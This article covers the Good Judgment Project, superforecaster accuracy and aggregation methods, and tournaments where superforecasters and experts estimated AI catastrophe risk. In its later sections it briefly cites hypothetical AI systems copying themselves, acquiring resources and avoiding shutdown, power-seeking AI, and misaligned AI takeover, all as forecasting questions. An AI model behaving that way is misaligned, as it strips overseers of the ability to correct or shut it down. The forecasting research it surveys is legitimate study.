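# The Good Judgment Project, Superforecasting and Forecasts about AI

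## How did the Good Judgment Project produce accurate forecasts?

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was a research team based at the University of Pennsylvania. It studied how well people can predict political and economic events and how to improve their predictions. Between 2011 and 2015, the team recruited thousands of volunteers, asked them for numerical probabilities, and won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. It called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about much larger questions, including how AI will progress and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The case for listening to them on AI rests largely on their record in this tournament, where a typical question stayed open for about three months.

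### Experts against simple rules

Before the tournament, Tetlock had studied expert forecasting, with discouraging results. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists to put probabilities on a wide range of events, from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the growth of emerging markets, and then waited to see what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In 1988, for example, he asked them to forecast up to five years ahead whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, which turn past frequencies into probabilities,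 and sometimes struggled to beat chance.

Experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, "hedgehogs" for experts who know one big thing and explain as much as possible with it, and "foxes" for those who know many small things and improvise from case to case. Foxes forecast better and had less "need for closure", the wish to settle a question quickly and end the ambiguity. Experts with a strong need for closure were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on long-range questions in their own field.

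Tetlock and colleagues interpret the book more cautiously than the many readers who took it as proof that experts do no better than guessing. The experts had no competition to win, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so the study showed how specialists usually forecast rather than how well they could forecast if they tried.

### The tournament and its scoring rule

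The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, began a forecasting contest in 2011 called the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, with five university-based teams. Each team built its own platform and recruited its own forecasters, but all answered the same questions, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that there were 100 to 150 questions a year, all of which US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and another whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by a set date.

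The teams had to give IARPA a probability for every open question every day. Volunteers could choose their questions and revise their forecasts whenever they liked. A forecast stood until the volunteer changed it or the question resolved, meaning its outcome was known.

IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950. The score adds up, across all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

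The rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

A good average score takes two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster who gives the historical frequency for everything can be perfectly calibrated and quite useless. Resolution, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of a question resolving, is giving high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. Fine distinctions between probabilities matter for resolution. In *The Value of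 Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to match common verbal expressions of likelihood, and found that the rounding consistently made them less accurate.

The Good Judgment Project won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that these combined forecasts beat the other teams by 40% and the plain average of the project's own untrained forecasters who worked alone by 60%. According to *The Superforecasters*, an article in Luckbox magazine, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year.

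### What training and teamwork added

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions, so it could test why it was winning. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the Year 1 experiment, which divided 1,593 people into nine groups. A third received no training, a third learned to imagine and compare scenarios, and a third learned to reason with probabilities. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in online teams. (Mellers and her co-authors give the team size as about 15 in one paper and as up to 25 in another.) Another 653 volunteers traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast.

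The training took about 45 minutes. People in the probability course learned to start from a comparison class. For a border dispute, for example, they would first consider how often similar disputes had led to the outcome being forecast, and then what was special about this one. They also learned to average several estimates, use existing statistical models where they could find them, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors.

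Both interventions worked. In Year 1 teams were more accurate than people who could only see the crowd's numbers, who were in turn more accurate than people working blind. That was not a foregone conclusion, since teams can also slide into conformity, and independent errors tend to cancel when one averages them. In Year 2 the project kept only the most effective conditions. The average Brier scores that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report for that year, on questions open for at least a month, were these:

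| Year 2 group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training did less for people who already had a team, and superforecasters in the first week of a question did about as well as untrained loners in the last. (People chose their own questions, so these raw averages do not compare like with like exactly. The main analyses correct for it.)

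Chang and colleagues studied the effect of the training in all four years. They report that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over those of untrained forecasters, though their own table shows 12% for Year 2. That is a remarkable improvement for a course that took less than an hour, and it lasted a whole forecasting season. The absolute gain was modest, with trained forecasters averaging 0.35 in Year 4 and untrained forecasters 0.38. The analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the results may not apply to less active forecasters.

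In Year 4, the trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles from the course they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. A module on political reasoning, which covered power players and institutional norms, showed no such benefit. These are correlations within the trained group, and some clearly reflect reverse causation. For example, forecasts tagged "post-mortem" did badly, most likely because people conduct post-mortems after they get something wrong.

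### Selecting the superforecasters

At the end of Year 1, the project put its top performers, roughly the best 2%, into elite teams. These 60 forecasters, five from each experimental condition, formed five teams of 12.

Some of the psychologists whom the project consulted expected this to fail because of regression to the mean. A person who finishes near the top of a large field has usually been both skilled and lucky. Only the skill carries over to the next year, so the group's scores should drift back towards the average. If political forecasting were all luck, the 60 should have scored about average in Year 2.

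The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign of regression to the mean. In Year 2, the superforecasters' combined forecasts already beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for Year 4. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the same thing happened the following year.

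That result is strong evidence of some skill, but it does not rule out luck in Year 1. The superforecasters received a flattering title and very capable teammates, and the project kept no comparison group of equally high scorers in ordinary conditions. The gain from these new surroundings could have outweighed some regression to the mean. They worked harder than the regular teams, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 and answering 95 questions on average against 61. They were also more likely to share news and question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Tetlock and his colleagues wrote that they had not yet tested how the group would have done without the label.

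The ordinary participants provide better evidence that skill persists. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied forecasts on 199 events by 743 people who took part in both years, excluding the elite teams. After the first 25 questions closed, they ranked these people and followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining questions. The gap between the two groups lasted the full two years and averaged about half a standard deviation.

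In the same study, accuracy correlated at 0.23 with a test of abstract pattern recognition, at about 0.2 with political knowledge and at 0.10 with actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view. Self-rated foxes did not forecast significantly better than self-rated hedgehogs. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier book, although a single question about which animal one resembles is a crude measure. The volunteers were also a narrow group to begin with. All had degrees, 83% were men, and they scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

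Forecasters' habits predicted their accuracy better than their traits did. Time spent deliberating had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, and the number of forecasts per question had a correlation of 0.49. Part of the second correlation arises because someone who returns to a question every week has newer information than someone who answers once. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating vanished, while the other associations held. Diligence improved scores in this tournament, but on questions where new information kept arriving and the answer came within months.

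### How much of a high rank is luck

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician Aldous (2019) studied the selection problem by simulating a tournament of 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities he knew. The 300 simulated contestants had typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. When two contestants' errors differ by 5 points, the more accurate one gets the better score about 75% of the time. Yet the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the few most accurate contestants never won.

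If every event were a coin toss, a perfect forecaster would say 50% each time and always get the same score. Someone who said 40% or 60% at random would do worse on average, but would have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, because their errors can happen to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. Among a hundred or more such forecasters, some would get very lucky.

Aldous's paradox undermines the superforecasters less than the headline result suggests. The paradox is strongest when the best contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, accurate contestants won more often, though still less often than one would expect. He also assumed that contestants err independently, whereas real people read the same newspapers and tend to err in the same direction. The project also picked 60 people rather than a single winner, and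 tested them again on new questions. A high finish in one season of 100 questions is still weak evidence of any one person's skill, but the group's repeat performance is much better evidence that the group as a whole was skilled.

### Combining the forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaborative work with an advantage of roughly 10% each. The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from the statistical method used to combine people's forecasts. The researchers measured these gains against different baselines, so the figures can't be added together.

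Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that nearly all the benefit of a plain average of forecasts comes from reducing noise, as people's random errors in opposite directions cancel out. But people also disagree because they know different things, and an average loses that knowledge, so it tends to be too close to 50%.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, offered a correction with a single adjustable number, and it outdid several widely used methods on the forecasts of more than 1,300 people about 69 events. First convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Take the geometric mean of the odds, which for *N* forecasters is the *N*th root of their product. Raise the result to a power *a*, and convert back:

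combined odds = [(*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*N*)]^*a*, and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The project extremized the combined forecasts it officially submitted, meaning it moved them further from 50%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. For example, if three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of their product, is 2.41, or a probability of 71%. Extremizing raises the mean odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 1 the forecast stays at 71%, and with *a* = 2 the odds become 5.81 and the forecast 85%, higher than any of the three individual forecasts. The project's best algorithm also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted old forecasts.

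A group should be more confident than any of its members when they have different evidence pointing the same way. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a coin. Someone draws a coin from a basket holding one fair coin and one with two heads, flips it, and gets heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two observers watched the same flip, both should say 2/3, and so should the pair. If each watched a different flip of that coin and saw heads, both should still say 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, so the right answer for the pair is 4/5. In the formula, the correct power is 1 for the shared flip and 2 for separate flips. Real forecasters share some evidence and have some of their own, so they fall somewhere in between, and it is impossible to tell where from their forecasts alone.

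Extremizing relies on an assumption about how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and it can make a forecast worse if that assumption is wrong. In the example of 60%, 70% and 80%, moving the forecast from 71% to 85% improves the Brier score by about 0.13 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.46 if it does not. The move improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 78% of the time. They may well happen less often than that when the forecasters have all read the same article or are already overconfident.

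Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone knows that a type of event happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify a forecast of 36%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 gives 6%, because the formula assumes that someone with no evidence would forecast 50%, so it treats both forecasts as evidence against the event. Any method of pooling information requires some estimate of what the forecasters believed before they saw different evidence, and the project did not routinely ask them.

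Aggregation algorithms have generally not made superforecasters significantly more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's methods commercially. That fits the theory, since people who spend months sharing articles and arguments will end up with much of the same evidence.

### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts?

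The best-known claim about the project is that its superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read classified material. The study behind this claim, by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues (2015), made a different comparison. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* reported something close to the claim in November 2013, and Mellers and colleagues repeated it in a 2017 paper as a finding about superforecasters.

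The project's "All Surveys Logit" algorithm was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where intelligence analysts traded on the same questions. The comparison covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that the algorithm drew on everyone who gave the project probabilities directly, both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and then weighted and extremized the result. The company says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. This admission is more believable because the company would benefit commercially from claiming that superforecasters did.

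The available evidence does not suggest that superforecasters alone would have won by more than the mixed crowd did. The project ran a superforecaster-only market the following year, and the company's data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the mixed-crowd algorithm.

A more damaging objection concerns how the forecasts were combined. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research consultancy's review, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) point out that Goldstein's team found the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The project's simple average did notably worse than the analysts. Only the weighted and extremized forecasts did clearly better, and Goldstein's team picked the best of these after the results were in, although they reply that several others came within 2% of it. Much of the 34.7% gap may therefore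 come from comparing a good algorithm with a thinly traded market. Nobody has published a test of the same algorithm on the analysts' own probabilities.

It is unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own areas of expertise. A commenter on the review noted that analysts specialise, and that someone who follows the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. A fair test would compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists on the specialists' own subject, and combine each crowd's forecasts by the same method. The one study technicalities and colleagues found that compared the two kinds of crowd was an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

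## What have superforecasters and AI experts forecast about AI catastrophe?

IARPA could score every answer because its questions resolved within months. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger wanted to ask about events such as human extinction by 2100. In the summer of 2021 they applied for a grant to run a tournament on such risks, Karger recalls in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people were citing the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of the main threats to humanity, recently published in *The Precipice*, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of experts thought.

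This work led to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with Tetlock as chief scientist and a core team that also included Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. The launch post, Tegan (2022), *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)*, published that December, described earlier forecasting research as a proof of concept done under unusually clean conditions. FRI wanted to study harder cases, including very unlikely events and outcomes decades away. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds much of the work on AI risk, gave it $6.3 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2022).

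### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 can't expect a prize for being right. No one would be alive to award it after an extinction, and if humanity survives, the result will come decades too late for a prize to motivate anyone.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way round this. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes, which the organisers can pay the same week. If you believe the other group is competent and trying to find the truth, your best guess about its answer is your own best guess about the truth.

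The weak point is what forecasters believe about the other group. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million. They could also all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to rule out the lazy answers, because the others can then match that person only by doing the work themselves. Their argument also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for forecasts about AI.

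They tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 online volunteers, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the test only covered questions that resolved within four weeks and for which anyone could look up the latest figures.

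A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths without any new policy was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth and may come from shared misconceptions.

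### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's team ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses these two numbers, but also lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions, which would be impossible with only 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

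The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could update a final time.

Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. FRI offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030, it used a modified form of reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. FRI scored the predictions about others, so participants had only an indirect incentive to report their own forecasts honestly.

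"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The final medians were these:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
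| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In the AI rows, the experts are the roughly 30 AI specialists. The 6% and 1% forecasts are for extinction from all causes, though people sometimes quote them as forecasts for extinction from AI, as Karger does at one point in his interview. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

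Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Karger points out that people can estimate that risk from a long historical record, and that the groups disagreed where no such record exists. They also agreed more about what to do than one would expect from the table. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

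It is hard to know how literally to take the smallest of these numbers. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction, the typical answer was about a million times lower if the question asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the two groups.

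### Why did the debate change so little?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Ideal reasoners who had the same evidence and trusted each other's honesty and competence should have moved closer together. The researchers attribute the lack of movement to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't be embarrassed by a result that proves them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

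Practical problems may also be part of the explanation. Some participants later said that they were tired by the time the two groups met and that comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring did not settle who was right either. People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median risk of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, just five people, gave a median of 0.24%. Hadshar suggests giving these forecasters more weight if reciprocal scores go with accuracy over the long run, which nobody has established. She also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters,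 a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. People with unusual views will also score badly if they assume that others share them, even if those views are correct. The most worried participants made this mistake and overestimated everyone else's forecasts of AI risk.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

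In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritise AI risk. FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far superforecasters and experts disagree in general.

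The question also differed from the XPT's. An "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with some of the reductions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

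Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. FRI therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants proposed events, estimated how likely each one was, and said how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't.

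FRI used these answers to calculate two scores. The "value of information" measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer to a question. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event 20% likely might drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of these two forecasts is still 25%, because anyone who expected to end up higher or lower should already have moved, but the person learns something either way. FRI calculates that a question like this is 5 to 10% as informative as finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least that informative.

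The "value of discrimination" measures how far the answer to a question should narrow the gap between the forecasts of two people who disagree. The top crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

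Karger's account of the sceptics' answers helps explain the low figure. They thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of emerging. If it did, their forecast of catastrophe would rise about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but remain far below the concerned group's. If it did not, their forecast would barely change, while the concerned group would become somewhat less worried. Most other good cruxes mattered to only one side. Concerned participants cared about progress in aligning AI with human goals and about war between major powers, which they thought could speed up investment in AI. Sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of argument, were not a strong crux for either group.

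FRI had hoped to find better cruxes, and others may still find them. FRI did not ask how the events were related, so nobody knows how much several of them together would change people's forecasts.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this around 2045.

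Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. That is partly right, but the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm. Besides extinction, it counted the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Some of the agreement may come from sceptics who expect AI to make life much worse without killing everyone.

### Superforecasters who are more worried

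Superforecasters' forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first stage of the XPT, at least one superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2030 at 21.9%, and at least one put it at zero. The group's final median was one in a million.

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, has published much higher numbers than the XPT superforecasters. In 2022, 13 of its forecasters gave a 25% chance to "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and the condition excludes futures in which another disaster strikes before such systems exist. The XPT had no such condition, and it counted deaths rather than takeovers. Unlike Samotsvety's forecast, it would include an AI-assisted attack that killed a billion people without any takeover, but not a takeover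 that left most people alive.

The term APS comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems will seek power. His own estimates vary a lot with the definition of catastrophe. He put about 14% on AI systems seeking power in unintended ways by 2070 and causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage, but 5% on existential catastrophe by the same date. He got the 14% by multiplying his probabilities for four steps: that such systems become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still find attractive (40%), and that some deployed systems do seek power with serious results (65%).

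Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are a little easier to compare. Hadshar's companion piece on timelines reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its test for AGI was a system that could pass for human under hostile questioning, against a person in the top 5% with access to experts. The XPT superforecasters gave 1%, 21% and 75% for the same years, but their question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They also made their last updates in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Even so, the difference of 30 percentage points for 2030 is probably too large to be explained by wording. The forecasts for 2100 are close, so here too the main disagreement is about timing.

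### Where the gap comes from

The sceptics and the concerned group started from different base rates. FRI found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid end to humanity very unlikely. In the XPT, people with low forecasts also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Concerned participants in the later project started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents. There are no similar cases against which to check either comparison. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see the dangerous behaviour first.

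Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The median superforecaster in the XPT expected an advanced AI system, one able to pass several specific tests, in 2060, and the median AI expert expected one in 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the short-run questions that have resolved, superforecasters by more. The disagreement about speed does not seem to fully explain the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters',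 down from about nine times.

The rest of the gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about what would happen once powerful AI existed. People with low forecasts thought that governments would regulate it, that safety research would keep growing, and that nobody would hand critical systems to something so risky. People with high forecasts thought that AI would get control of those systems because it would be so much more efficient, and that safety research was falling behind.

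Karger also sees a clue in the forecasts of economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave less than 3%. He suggests the superforecasters expected society to absorb new abilities gradually and under regulation. But the evidence for this difference is weak. In Hadshar's breakdown of participants who also answered the later survey, the 25% comes from five AI experts. The median among the 23 AI experts who answered the same question in that survey was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

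The same survey defined "transformative AI" as exactly this kind of growth and asked how likely it was by 2070. The AI experts said 15% and the superforecasters 3.8%. Both groups gave the event a higher probability by 2070 than by 2100, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label "transformative AI" seems to have changed the answers, even among people with a record of careful forecasting.

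A last explanation is self-selection. Superforecasters are used to spending months on forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but few working scientists would spend their time this way, and those who agree to may be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. FRI mentions a similar suggestion from early reviewers of its 2023 project, and noticed that the sceptics there were better at meeting deadlines, but it did not measure anyone's personality. The XPT's experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that community may worry about AI because they have studied the risk for longer, or they may have joined because they were already inclined to believe in it.

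## Whose forecasts about AI deserve more credence?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. On AI, the experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

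| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four outcomes, so anyone who failed to expect it was likely to underestimate all four. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

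Experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

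Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. The results are therefore weak evidence about who would foresee a sharp break with the past.

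FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A real relationship would be hard to detect, because thirty-eight questions are a noisy measure of one person's skill, as Aldous's simulations suggest, and nearly everyone in the XPT was a fairly good forecaster. The results therefore don't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, but they don't support dismissing either the worried or the unworried participants as bad forecasters.

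### A larger panel, and one confusing question

The XPT had few AI specialists, and many of them had ties to effective altruism. In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

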